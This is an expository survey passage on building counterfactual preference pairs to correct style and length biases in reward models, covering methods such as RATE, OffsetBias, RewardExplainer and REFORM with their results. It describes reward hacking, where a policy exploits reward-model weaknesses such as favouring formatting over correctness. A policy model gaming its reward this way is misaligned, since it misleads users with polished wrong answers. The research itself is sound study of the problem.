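In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) first select pairs in which neither answer has a given style, such as jargon or list formatting, and then add that style to the rejected answer. If the chosen answer already had bullets, adding them to the rejected one would make the two match in style rather than differ. The researchers keep each pair's original label, reasoning that bullets do not make a worse answer better, so any mistake in that label carries over.

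The next step is to instruct the rewriter. Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to change the property in question and nothing else, then read the output and revised the instruction. At first, when an answer took the form of a question, GPT-4o often answered it instead of rewriting it, so they added a sentence to the instruction forbidding this.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more controlled procedure for rewriting answers to find out which properties raise a reward model's scores. A language model first copies out the short passages that show the property being tested. The rewriter then edits at those points, with instructions to preserve everything else as closely as possible, including errors.

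The instruction about errors matters because a capable rewriter asked to put "February 2100 has 29 days" into bullets may well correct 29 to 28. Both answers in the pair would then be correct, but the formatted one would still be labelled as rejected, which would teach the reward model to penalize formatting.

A person or, more often, another language model must then check the pairs. For their training pairs, He and colleagues have a judge confirm that the style appears only in the rejected answer and that the chosen answer is still better. The judge sees the two answers in random order, because language models sometimes favour whichever comes first. After this check, the three sets contained 811, 775 and 528 pairs.

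Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) use a stricter check in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*. They train judges, language models that decide whether a single answer meets a criterion such as correctness, but their pairs change content and keep style. DeepSeek-V3.2 writes an answer that should get the opposite verdict from the original. A different model, DeepSeek-R1, then compares the two answers in both orders, and the team keeps the pair only if both comparisons match the intended label. If the pair fails, DeepSeek-V3.2 gets a limited number of attempts to rewrite it before the team discards it.

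This audit tests the label but not whether length and style stayed the same, which depends on how well the rewriter followed its instructions. A count of the words, bullets and bold phrases in both versions would be easy to add.

Many of the surviving pairs will be too easy to be worth training on. Srivastava and colleagues train a baseline reward model on the original data and keep only the new pairs that it ranks wrongly or with low confidence. This saves effort but raises the share of wrong labels. Suppose 5% of 1,000 new pairs are mislabelled, and the baseline model picks the truly better answer 80% of the time. Keeping only the pairs where the model's choice differs from the label retains 190 of the 950 correctly labelled pairs and 40 of the 50 mislabelled ones, so the share of wrong labels rises from 5% to 17%. Labels therefore need checking before this filter is applied, and Srivastava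 and colleagues do verify theirs.

Finally, developers mix the new pairs with ordinary data, which can work much better than training on the pairs alone. On a 100-point accuracy measure averaged over six criteria, Zangooei and colleagues' judge scored 74.5 before training, 75.9 after training on the pairs alone, 87.9 on the original data alone and 90.4 on both. The pairs alone helped so little partly because the judge was trained to compare two answers but tested on one at a time, a problem that reward models don't have. Bharadwaj and colleagues add examples from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on answers from two anonymous chatbots, to keep the training data from drifting too far from normal use.

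### What rewriters change by accident

Some styles are easier to isolate than others. Bharadwaj and colleagues print sample rewrites of short answers about the benefits of exercise. The list rewrite isolates the formatting well, turning a sentence that names better heart health, stronger bones and improved mood into a numbered list of the same benefits. The length rewrite also changes the content. It adds that the exercise should be aerobic, last at least 30 minutes and happen daily, and it replaces "stress" with cortisol levels. A reader could reasonably prefer or reject it because of these changes.

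He and colleagues have a similar problem with one of their styles, the use of precise uncertainty to seem credible. Their example starts from "You can expect around 70% accuracy" and adds a claim of roughly 80–90% confidence in that estimate. Nothing in the prompt supports the confidence figure. A reward model that scores the second version lower may be penalizing the invented number, as a good reward model should.

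Sometimes the property being changed doesn't apply to the text. Reber and colleagues asked for changes of sentiment in a neutral question about folding clothes, and after two rewrites the question was whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". They looked for such cases and avoided datasets where the property was often undefined. Srivastava and colleagues argue that even when a paraphrase preserves the content, the variations it introduces don't resemble the range of styles that a reward model scores in use.

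One remedy is to edit answers with rules instead of a language model. *DynaCF* (2026), a method that measures how far a reward model's preferences depend on style, uses rules suited to each domain to make style-neutral versions of chosen answers. A rule that deletes asterisks cannot change 28 to 29, but it also cannot tone down a boast. Where no valid variant exists, *DynaCF* sets the measured sensitivity to zero, so a style that the rules cannot edit looks harmless.

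### Rewriting twice

RATE, the double-rewriting method from Reber and colleagues, leaves the language model in place and tries to cancel its side effects. Write add(y) for answer y rewritten to have a property, and remove(y) for y rewritten to lack it. The estimated effect of the property on the score r is

d = r(add(y)) − r(remove(add(y))) if y starts without the property

d = r(add(remove(y))) − r(remove(y)) if y starts with it

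and RATE averages d over all the answers.

To see why comparing two rewrites helps, suppose the score is g + h, where g depends on the property and on whatever the rewriter leaves alone, and h depends on what it changes by accident, such as spelling. The score difference between a rewrite and the original includes changes in both g and h. If both texts are rewrites, their h terms come from the same distribution, so they cancel on average and leave only the change in g. This proves the result under the two assumptions mentioned earlier.

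In one of their examples, a short list of the advantages of solid-state drives begins "Pros for ssd's". GPT-4o made it longer and also corrected the heading to "Pros for SSDs". It then shortened the result. The reward model ArmoRM gave these scores:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.134 |
| Rewritten to be longer | 0.174 |
| Rewritten again to be shorter | 0.163 |

Comparing the longer version with the original gives a length effect of 0.040, while comparing it with the second rewrite gives 0.010.

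The example also shows a weakness, because GPT-4o's second rewrite did not bring the text back to its original length. The original's first point says only that smaller form factors are available, but the twice-rewritten version still explains that the drives come in smaller sizes than hard disks. Some of the drop from 0.040 to 0.010 may therefore reflect a smaller difference in length. One example proves little, but incomplete reversal would make RATE understate the effect of length, which is a reason for caution about the suggestion that reported length bias is mainly an artefact.

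The method did well in tests where Reber and colleagues knew the right answer. In the vowel test, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as they added more typos, while the RATE estimate stayed close to zero. They ran a second test on a classifier that scores the sentiment of film reviews, where length should hardly matter. As they selected samples in which long reviews were more and more often positive, a plain comparison of long and short reviews showed a growing effect of length, but the RATE estimate again stayed near zero.

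RATE is a measuring tool, but its method of rewriting text twice could also produce training pairs. For a tie, a developer would pair a formatted version of an answer with a version that the rewriter had formatted and then stripped of formatting. For an opposed pair, the rewriter would have to format the plain correct answer and then strip it in the same way. Cost is a minor obstacle, since rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost Reber and colleagues about $60. The larger drawback is that each extra rewrite could change the content.

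### "Rewritten means rejected"

In most pairs with added style, only one of the two answers is rewritten. If GPT-4o always rewrites the rejected answer and never the chosen one, the reward model can rank all of these pairs correctly by recognising GPT-4o's writing, without learning anything about bullets or correctness.

The worked case shows this if we add a weight t, the score that a model gives to traces of the rewriter. For a plain correct answer against a rewritten wrong one with bullets, the margin is a − b − t. If a and b stay at the even split of 0.69 each and t falls to −3, the correct answer wins the added pairs 95% of the time. The original pairs contain no rewritten text, so training on them doesn't change t. But when the formatted wrong answer comes straight from a chatbot, t doesn't apply, and the correct answer still wins only 50% of the time, despite the low loss on the added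 pairs.

There is decent indirect evidence that reward models can pick up such signals. Liu and colleagues, the RRM team, added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of chosen answers. They then added the same phrase at random to answers from another model and ran best-of-N sampling. An ordinary reward model's selections were less robust to the phrase than RRM's. A fixed opening phrase is much easier to spot, though, than a rewriter's taste in sentence structure.

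Reward models also respond to subtler signs of who wrote a text, even when nobody has trained them to. Malik and colleagues had reward models score answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models built on a given base model, or on its close relatives, ranked that model's answers slightly higher than other reward models did, and the difference was statistically significant.

No published study seems to have measured the shortcut directly. A simple test would be to have the same rewriter pass over a few hundred answers without changing their style or content, then check whether training on the added pairs lowers the scores of these copies relative to the originals. Another option is to train a second reward model on pairs whose rejected answers have had only this empty rewrite. If it improves as much as the first, the added style did not cause the improvement. He and colleagues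 train a control group on an equal amount of ordinary preference data. That rules out extra training as the explanation for their gains, but it can't separate the effect of the added style from that of the traces left by the rewriter.

In Bharadwaj and colleagues' training pairs, GPT-4o rewrote only the rejected answer, so a model could have learned simply to dislike GPT-4o's rewrites. Their test pairs use RATE's double rewriting, which means GPT-4o has rewritten both answers, and a model that had learned only this shortcut would have little basis for choosing between them. The shortcut could still have weakened the training, but it is unlikely to explain the improvement on their tests.

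Developers can also balance the pairs so that rewritten answers are chosen as often as they are rejected. Traces of rewriting then no longer predict the label. Srivastava and colleagues partly do this by improving some answers and damaging others, and Zangooei and colleagues rewrite answers to reverse the original verdict. Neither method guarantees an even split. A dataset of mostly correct answers will yield mostly damaged rewrites, and a later filter may remove more of one kind than the other, so it is worth counting both kinds again at the end.

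### Planted errors are easier to spot

Another problem with pairs with damaged content is that deliberate errors may differ from natural ones. The best evidence comes from the factuality questions in RewardBench 2. Malik and colleagues collected natural errors, which language models made when simply answering the question, and errors from models that were also told to include subtle factual mistakes.

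GPT-4o sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate, and the team assembled sets of one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each set. The team discarded about 30% of the sets because the two models disagreed.

They then compared versions of the test in which the wrong answers were natural errors, induced errors or both. The version with only natural errors was the hardest for reward models. Malik and colleagues conclude that reward models are good at noticing induced errors, though they report only which versions were harder, not by how much. Natural errors alone would have left too few questions, so the team used 213 natural and 269 induced cases.

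There are at least two plausible reasons for the difference. First, a natural error usually comes from something the model has learned wrongly, and a reward model built on a similar language model may have learned the same thing. An induced error is a deliberate change to something the model has learned correctly, so a reward model with similar knowledge can detect it. Second, induced errors can be odd. One rejected answer in the benchmark refers to a "bat-smacking bonus" in Test cricket, which reads as if it was made up on request. Recognising which model wrote an answer seems to matter less, since drawing all four answers from the same model made no clear difference to the difficulty.

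Some of the gap could come from the labels instead. Natural errors are harder for GPT-4o and Claude to judge too, and when a label is wrong, a reward model that judges the pair correctly is marked wrong. Requiring two judges to agree reduces this problem, but it does not catch cases where both make the same mistake.

A reward model trained on counterfactual pairs may learn to catch planted errors but still miss natural ones. For example, someone who believes that February 2100 has 29 days will give a tidy argument from divisibility by 4, and every step will fit the conclusion. A rewriter that has to damage a correct answer may change 28 to 29 but leave in the sentence about divisibility by 400. The reward model can then detect the error from the contradiction alone, without using the leap-year rule. During reinforcement learning, it will mostly face natural errors, because the policy's mistakes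 come from failed attempts to answer correctly.

The same gap can inflate test results. If a developer uses the same prompt to plant errors in both the training and test answers, test accuracy may rise a lot with little improvement on real mistakes. Planted errors can still be hard to detect, as in RM-Bench's example about Schrödinger's cat, where only one word is changed. This is a reason to make them small and consistent with the rest of the answer.

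Developers can collect natural errors where answers can be checked. For the maths questions in RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues sampled five answers from each of several models, took the majority result as the reference and paired correct answers with wrong ones. They still verified every item by hand, because even the best models were unreliable graders. A developer could build training pairs the same way, then use a formatting program to give both answers the same layout. Correcting a naturally wrong answer also works, because the rejected answer is a real mistake that no rewriter has edited. But the chosen answer then contains traces of the rewriting, so the training set also needs pairs in which the rewritten answer is the rejected one.

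## What happens when the rejected answer is given the favoured style?

When developers add bullets to the wrong answer, a reward model can rank the pair correctly by penalizing bullets alone. A weaker preference for bullets after training is therefore not evidence that the model has learned anything about errors. Most experiments with such pairs measured this preference carefully but measured correctness only superficially.

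### Wrong answers that read better

In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) built an early set of these pairs. They first asked GPT-4 for wrong answers with a named bias, such as excessive length or spurious detail, but struggled to get any difficult enough to be useful. So they asked only for errors and relied on GPT-4 to write the answers in its usual polished style.

Park and colleagues built the pairs in two ways. For 3,062 pairs, GPT-4 altered the request slightly and answered the altered version, and this off-topic answer was the rejected one. The chosen answer responded to the original request and came from a weaker model or an existing dataset. For the other 5,442 pairs, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote a rejected answer with a deliberate fault, such as a false statement or a missing part, and the chosen answer was an existing reference answer. They discarded about 60% of what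 they generated, including every pair that two existing judges both ranked correctly.

Park and colleagues used the pairs to retrain FsfairX-LLaMA3, the reward model that strongly favoured bold type in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Training on new data can erase what a model learned before, so they trained an intermediate version on the new pairs plus part of the original data, then blended its weights with the original model's. The last two rows of the table come from EvalBiasBench, a set of 80 pairs that they selected or wrote by hand.

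| Test | Pairs | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Chat | 358 | 99.4 | 97.2 |
| RewardBench, Chat Hard | 456 | 65.1 | 80.7 |
| RewardBench, Safety | 740 | 87.8 | 89.0 |
| RewardBench, Reasoning | 1,968 | 86.4 | 90.6 |
| Wrong answer is much longer | 17 | 41.2 | 82.4 |
| Wrong answer draws on familiar knowledge | 12 | 91.7 | 58.3 |

The rejected answers contained real mistakes, so this set could in principle have taught the model about correctness. But much of the 15.6-point gain on Chat Hard probably comes from learning to notice when an answer addresses a different question, which is only a narrow part of judging substance. Of the 456 pairs in Chat Hard, 419 come from LLMBar, a benchmark of tempting answers that fail to follow the instruction, and Park and colleagues had adapted their off-topic recipe from LLMBar. When they left the off-topic pairs out of the training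 of a companion judge (a language model that writes out its verdict), its accuracy on LLMBar fell from 81.4% to 67.2%. The rise on Reasoning is more encouraging, though the maths items in that section have the LaTeX-box fault.

On familiar knowledge, the count fell from 11 pairs to 7, a drop small enough to be chance. These items test close reading. In one, a speaker was "too shy" and "just kept the ice there", and the wrong answer explains the usual idiom about breaking the ice. A reward model that had become more sensitive to substance should have improved on such items.

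GPT-4 wrote most of the rejected answers and a mixture of models wrote the chosen ones, so the reward model could also have lowered its loss by penalizing GPT-4's style. Park and colleagues suggest that this may have contributed to the gains. They also warn that counter-examples introduce an opposite bias, and that fixing one bias with another may be unstable.

### When the style counts against an answer

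Later measurements support that warning. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark JudgeBiasBench from pairs that people had labelled. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to remove a feature from the better answer and add it to the worse one, then used a stronger Gemini model to filter out pairs whose ranking the edits had reversed. Their main measure, the bias sensitivity rate, is the share of a reward model's originally correct rankings that become wrong after the edits.

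Formatting was among the most damaging features. Across seven existing reward models, it reversed between 20% and 50% of previously correct rankings. The lower rates may partly reflect faulty test items, since annotators who checked 16 of the formatting pairs found that the edits had changed which answer was better in two.

Zhou and colleagues then trained reward models on ordinary preference data, on the same data with Park and colleagues' pairs added, and on the same data with their own pairs added instead. For these last pairs, GPT-4o wrote new wrong answers that contained subtle errors and prominently displayed a specified feature. The table gives results for models built on Qwen2.5-7B, pooled across nine features, including formatting. The "contrastive" loss compares the chosen answer with all the rejected answers at once instead of one at a time.

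| Training | Accuracy before edits (%) | Accuracy after edits (%) | Sensitivity rate (%) | RM-Bench (%) | JudgeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 77.0 | 56.9 | 33.3 | 69.8 | 60.9 |
| Plus OffsetBias pairs | 77.4 | 60.9 | 29.6 | 69.6 | 61.4 |
| Plus pairs with named features | 75.9 | 77.7 | 14.4 | 71.2 | 63.1 |
| Same pairs, contrastive loss | 75.5 | 80.5 | 12.2 | 71.3 | 58.3 |

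The OffsetBias pairs helped only a little. The newer pairs helped far more, but they had the advantage of displaying the same features that the benchmark tests.

In the last two rows, accuracy is higher after the edits than before. A reward model unaffected by style should be about equally accurate on both versions. One that does better when the wrong answer has the style and the right answer lacks it probably penalises the style. The difference is 1.8 points with the pairwise loss and 5.0 with the contrastive loss, and it reaches 6.5 with the contrastive loss in a model built on Llama 3.1 8B. Alternatively, the Gemini filter may have kept rewritten pairs whose better answer was especially clear. Putting the style on the better answer and checking whether accuracy drops would be a simple way to distinguish these explanations, but Zhou and colleagues report no such test.

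The sensitivity rate would not reveal that a reward model penalizes formatting. It counts only correct rankings that the edits turn into wrong ones, and every edit moves the favoured style from the better answer to the worse one, so such a model would get an excellent score.

Of the benchmarks, JudgeBench tests correctness most directly, using right and wrong answers to hard questions in knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. Adding the newer pairs raised the JudgeBench score by 2.2 points with the pairwise loss but lowered it by 4.0 points with the contrastive loss, from 62.3% for a contrastive model trained on ordinary data. These changes are too small and inconsistent to suggest that the pairs made the models better at finding errors. Quadrupling the number of styled wrong answers per example lowered the sensitivity rate by less than a point, and it also lowered the scores on RewardBench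 by 1.5 points and RM-Bench by 1.3.

### Five styles, measured against people

Bharadwaj and colleagues, who presented their work at the ICLR conference in 2026, took a different approach to deciding how much liking for a style is too much. They asked people. Their study covers five styles:

- length, meaning extra words that add little
- structure, mainly lists
- jargon that the reader does not need
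- sycophancy, or agreeing with the user and echoing their views
- vagueness, where many broad claims replace a few specific ones

Vagueness differs from the other four because a vague answer says less. A model that learns to penalize it has learned something about substance.

For each style they assembled 100 questions and two versions of an answer to each, one with the style and one without, using RATE's double rewriting. Let Δsᵢ be the score of the styled version minus the score of the plain one on pair i, and let hᵢ be 1 if most people preferred the styled version and 0 otherwise. With 1[·] equal to 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false, the two measures are

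Skew = (1/N) Σ 1[Δsᵢ > 0]

Miscalibration = (1/N) Σ | 1[Δsᵢ > 0] − hᵢ |

Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model favours the styled version. Miscalibration is the share in which its choice differs from the majority of three people. A model can match people's skew and still be badly miscalibrated if both favour the styled version half the time but on different questions. For sycophancy, people chose the more agreeable version about half the time and the reward models slightly less often, yet the models disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of pairs.

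Online participants judged four of the styles. Three of the researchers judged vagueness because those questions needed specialist knowledge, which is a weakness because they knew what the study was about. The published agreement rates imply that, after the team removed ties and full splits, all three voters agreed on about 57% of the remaining vagueness pairs, 42% of the structure pairs and only 16% of the length pairs. With so little agreement on length, a reward model could get close to zero miscalibration on that style only by luck.

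Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models trained on the second version of the Skywork collection. This popular public set of preference pairs includes OffsetBias. On average, the models favoured the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. They favoured the structured version 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did.

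The team also looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs. When only one of the two answers was structured, it was labelled the better answer 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one used jargon. Labellers may have preferred lists in this natural data because the answers with lists also had better content, but people preferred structure even more in the test pairs, where both answers had roughly the same content.

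### Structure and sycophancy got worse

To repair the reward models, the team added between 500 and 1,000 training pairs per style, each with the style applied to the rejected answer. For structure and jargon, they also mixed in 250 Chatbot Arena examples, sampled to match how often the style occurs naturally. They trained a separate version of each reward model for each style.

Averaged over the five styles, miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Average RewardBench scores hardly changed. But miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% on structure, the formatting style, and from 40.6% to 44.4% on sycophancy.

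| Style | Added pairs | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1,000 | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Structure | 750 | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |
| Jargon | 750 | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Sycophancy | 500 | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Vagueness | 1,000 | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |

The whole improvement comes from jargon and vagueness. Miscalibration rose by an average of 1.7 points across the other three styles. The intervals are wide enough that the rise on structure and the fall on length could both be noise. They are probably too wide, because the formula treats the results before and after training as independent samples when both come from the same pairs.

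Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two rises to overcorrection. The reward models already matched people on structure and were slightly less sycophantic than people, so pairs that penalized these styles could only move the models away from human choices. This description is correct, and the skew figures support it, but the mistake was avoidable. The team had compared the models' skew with people's before designing the repair, and by that standard structure didn't need repair.

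Whether this result is overcorrection depends on the standard. After training, the models still scored the structured version higher in about 80% of pairs, which is less often than people prefer it, so they overcorrected if the goal is to match human preferences. A developer who regards formatting as a pure nuisance would want the structured version to win only 50% of the time when the content is the same, and would see the fall from about 90% to 80% as progress, but too little. The standard matters for sycophancy too, because a reward model that matched human preferences would reward flattery as often as people enjoy it.

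The human standard for structure is also somewhat doubtful. Participants were instructed to pay close attention to the content and formatting of the answers, which may have led them to give formatting more weight than they otherwise would. In addition, the printed instruction for removing structure in the second rewrite is a copy of the one for removing flattery. This is most likely an error in the appendix, because two equally structured answers are unlikely to have produced a preference of nearly 90%.

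The bigger limitation is that none of these test pairs has a right and a wrong answer. A reward model's preference for lists can match people's when the content is the same, yet the model can still score a wrong answer with a list above a right answer without one. Measured against human preferences, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, one of the four models, needed no correction for its preference for structure. But in Zhou and colleagues' tests, adding formatting to the worse answer and removing it from the better one reversed 46.8% of the rankings that the same model had got right.

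### Did the models become more discerning?

Together, the two measures give a rough check on whether the added pairs taught the reward model anything beyond a general dislike of the style. Each time training switches the model's preference from the styled version to the plain one, skew falls. Miscalibration also falls if people preferred the plain version, but rises if they preferred the styled one. The net share of pairs that moved towards people's choice is therefore half the sum of the two falls, and the net share that moved away is half their difference.

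For jargon, the falls of 25.8 and 17.0 points correspond to 21.4 points of change towards people's preferences and 4.4 points away from them, so 83% of the net change agreed with people. A model that always favoured less jargon would have agreed with them about as often, because people preferred the version with less jargon in 79% of all pairs. For length, 61% of the change agreed with people, who preferred the shorter version in 66% of pairs.

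| Style | Share of net change that agreed with people | How often people preferred the plain version |
|---|---|---|
| Jargon | 83% | 79% |
| Length | 61% | 66% |
| Structure | 27% | about 10% |
| Sycophancy | 26% | about 50% |

Structure is the only style for which the change clearly matched people's judgements better than a blanket dislike of the style would have, and for sycophancy the match was worse. With 100 pairs per style and noisy votes, neither difference means much. The calculation suggests that the added pairs mostly changed how much the models liked each style and did little to help them tell when the style was appropriate. Vagueness is missing from the table because the paper's text does not give the human rate. It improved the most, with 88% of the net change agreeing with people, and it is the style most closely tied to what an answer says.

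RewardBench is the study's only measure of correctness, and Bharadwaj and colleagues call it coarse. A flat score is consistent with the model keeping its existing ability to judge answers without improving it.

They also trained one model on several styles at once, using 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness. Skew fell from 60.1% to 45.2% on length, from 47.5% to just over 23% on jargon, and from about 61% to 38.5% on vagueness. Miscalibration fell by 3.6, 15.1 and 17.9 points, respectively. These gains are nearly as large as those from the separate runs, which used more pairs per style, so pairs for different styles do not seem to interfere much with each other. Performance on RewardBench fell by about 0.9%. But the team chose these three styles because the separate runs had improved them. Nobody knows how a combined model would perform if it were also trained on pairs for structure,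 the style most developers would want to include.

### Letting the reward model reveal its own biases

Bharadwaj and colleagues chose their five styles in advance, whereas RewardExplainer, the method from He and colleagues, uses a small language model to propose what affects the score. This model, the explainer, receives a prompt with a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring answer and suggests reasons for the difference, such as "restates the user's situation". A rewriter then adds the proposed behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The method accepts the reason if the lower-scoring answer's score rises and the other answer's score falls.

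He and colleagues trained the explainer on the results, using reasons that passed as preferred outputs and reasons that failed as rejected ones. For FsfairX, 48% of the reasons proposed by the best trained explainer passed in both directions, compared with 36% for GPT-4o. Passing is a stronger test than sounding plausible because the reason has to predict how the reward model will respond.

A reason that passes may still be a good reason. Reward models should favour answers that correct a false premise, for example. To separate biases from merits, He and colleagues took 50 preference pairs and kept a reason only if it passed both edits and the reward model had disagreed with the human label on that pair. GPT-5.5 then merged the survivors and filtered them. For RM-Mistral, a reward model with 7 billion parameters, this produced six biases:

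- padding
- polished, prestigious wording
- repeating the user's own details back to them
- widening the scope beyond the question
- assertive phrasing
- precise statements of uncertainty

In a separate analysis of the same reward model, the explainer identified a preference for lists, numbered points and headings, but this preference was not in the list of biases. The search covered only 50 pairs, all of which were cases where the model disagreed with people, so it would tend to miss a bias that people share. Bharadwaj and colleagues had the same difficulty with structure. Any method that uses human preference to decide what counts as a bias will be weakest at detecting biases toward formatting that humans like.

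For each bias, GPT-4o rewrote the rejected answers in 500 pairs from the Skywork collection. Strict checks left 775 of an expected 3,000 pairs for RM-Mistral. He and colleagues mixed the remaining pairs with an equal number of ordinary ones, fine-tuned three reward models on the mix, and compared each with a control trained only on ordinary data.

### More data did most of the work

The main test was RewardHackBench, which Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) introduced in *HARVE*. It has 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a flawed one that exploits a weakness of reward models. For 784 pairs, lawyers wrote or revised good answers to questions about law, policy and compliance. GPT-5 mini then rewrote each answer to introduce one flaw, such as a bogus authority, a missing reasoning step or the omission of a necessary caveat. The flawed versions are on average only 1% longer, so length is of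 little help in telling them from the good ones. The other 419 pairs are the LLMBar items from RewardBench, sorted by whether the flawed answer is off-topic or hides its flaw behind good style.

| Reward model | Training | RewardHackBench, all (%) | Broken reasoning (%) | Style over substance (%) | JudgeBiasBench (%) | JudgeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | None | 70.2 | 77.1 | 74.6 | 62.6 | 58.6 |
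| FsfairX | Ordinary pairs | 74.8 | 77.1 | 79.8 | 65.1 | 59.4 |
| FsfairX | Half styled pairs | 77.8 | 81.4 | 78.8 | 70.4 | 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral | None | 70.2 | 77.9 | 72.0 | 69.0 | 63.5 |
| RM-Mistral | Ordinary pairs | 76.2 | 79.3 | 75.7 | 70.1 | 61.6 |
| RM-Mistral | Half styled pairs | 78.7 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.5 | 62.2 |
| Skywork-V2 1.7B | None | 76.9 | 77.9 | 80.3 | 75.8 | 70.7 |
| Skywork-V2 1.7B | Ordinary pairs | 77.6 | 77.9 | 79.8 | 76.4 | 71.5 |
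| Skywork-V2 1.7B | Half styled pairs | 78.0 | 77.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

For all three models, at least 60% of the improvement came from further training on ordinary pairs, which contained no counterfactuals. FsfairX, for example, gained 7.6 points on RewardHackBench with the method, but a control trained further on ordinary data alone gained 4.6. Bharadwaj and colleagues had no such control, so some of their improvement might also have come from extra training, although it would be surprising if ordinary data caused a 30-point drop in the preference for vagueness.

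In the style-over-substance category, where one would expect the styled pairs to help most, they did no better than ordinary pairs. The difference was two answers out of 193 for FsfairX, one for RM-Mistral and none for Skywork-V2. On JudgeBiasBench, the styled pairs beat the control by about 5 points for the two older models and by 0.3 for Skywork-V2, whose makers had curated its data more carefully.

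The best sign of improved judgement comes from the broken-reasoning category, where the flaws concern content and the layout stays the same. The two older models beat their controls there by 4 and 5 points. That is six or seven answers out of 140, so the test would be worth repeating with more items. There was no comparable gain on JudgeBench, which uses right and wrong answers to hard questions. The three models changed by +0.9, +0.6 and −1.2 points against the control.

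Liu and colleagues found a similar limit when they fine-tuned eight reward models on about 160 HARVE training pairs mixed with ordinary data. The models improved on the kinds of flaw they had trained on. On the Hard split of RM-Bench, where a plain correct answer competes with a more elaborate wrong one, the scores of six models changed by 0.6 points or less. RM-Mistral and FsfairX gained up to 3.5 and 2.0 points, respectively. A large effect on Hard would have been surprising, since there were so few pairs and layout was held constant in them.

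### Searching for answers the model misjudges

REFORM, the method in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), uses the reward model to write answers that it will misjudge, without first describing a bias.

To find a bad answer that scores too high, they start with a language model trained on reversed preferences, which tends to produce bad answers. As it writes, they take its five most probable next tokens at each step and pick the one that most increases

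r(x, text so far + token) + α log π(token)

where r is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the language model gives the token, and α sets how much fluency counts. To find a good answer that scores too low, they start with a well-behaved language model and pick the token that most decreases r − α log π. (The paper prints a plus sign in this second expression, which would favour improbable tokens and must be a misprint.) A generated answer becomes training data only if it reverses the ranking, so that a bad answer outscores the original good one or a good answer scores below the original bad one.

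REFORM therefore creates some pairs where the rejected answer is given a style that the reward model overrates, and others where the chosen answer is given a style that it underrates. A model cannot rank both kinds correctly just by penalizing generated text, so it is less likely to learn the shortcut of treating rewritten answers as rejected.

REFORM's search found scoring errors involving spelling and capitals without instructions to look for either. One prompt asked how to steal and share someone's personal data. The original rejected answer, a fluent description of malware, scored 2.8, but REFORM found a misspelled answer recommending "phishig" that scored 6.0. It also found a refusal to help with a cyberattack, written in erratic capitals, that scored −1.2, while the original rejected answer, which explained how to do it, scored 2.1. Most chatbots don't write with such misspellings or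 erratic capitals, though, so some of the training effort goes into faults that a policy is unlikely to exploit.

Pathmanathan and Huang applied the search to the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, because they thought these influence the model most. The added answers enlarged two safety datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU's BeaverTails, by about 10%. They then trained new reward models from scratch and tested them on preferred answers that another language model had made wordier, repetitive, misspelled or full of capitals. On average the new models lost less accuracy than ordinary reward models did, although they still did poorly on capitals. The search itself had produced several of these styles, so the test gives little evidence about new ones.

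Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on HH-RLHF and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails. With 512 test pairs in each dataset, those are losses of three and nine pairs. When the researchers instead fine-tuned a finished reward model on the BeaverTails failures alone, accuracy fell to 51.5%, barely above guessing. Adding a penalty for drifting from the original model's internal representations raised it only to 52.3%.

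The labels in both tests are based on harm, and sometimes the preferred answer is only the less harmful of the two. In the example about personal data, the answer labelled as better also recommends phishing and malware. A reward model could therefore pass all of REFORM's tests and still score a formatted but incorrect "29 days" above a plain, correct "28".

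## What happens when length and content are varied separately?

In a 2026 AAAI paper on length bias, Kim and colleagues trained reward models on answers of about equal length, so that only content, and not a general penalty on length, could separate them. The preference for long answers disappeared, but the reward models scored close to chance on most tests of which answer is better. Oddly, policies trained with them did far better than before on a length-corrected chat benchmark.

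### Rewriting for length and for content

The team started from 699,000 preference pairs and sorted the answers into five length bins: 1 to 41 tokens, 41 to 98, 98 to 204, 204 to 377, and 377 to 5,220. They treated two answers in the same bin as equally long, although lengths in the last bin vary widely. They kept pairs whose preferred answer was longer and in a different bin, dropped those that matched the shortest bin with the longest, and sampled 50,000 of the remaining 225,358.

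GPT-4o-mini then rewrote the answers in two ways. A content-fixed rewrite keeps the meaning but changes the length to match the other answer in the pair, by adding or cutting filler, repeating a point, paraphrasing, or turning prose into bullets. A length-fixed rewrite keeps the length but changes the content. In the paper's example, a musician's "fourth studio album" becomes his fifth, and his career starts in the 1980s instead of the 1970s.

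Training treats every length-fixed rewrite as worse than the original, which is doubtful for some of them. Rewrites are allowed to elaborate, for example, and many readers would prefer the elaborated version of the same answer, which names two hit songs and the albums they came from.

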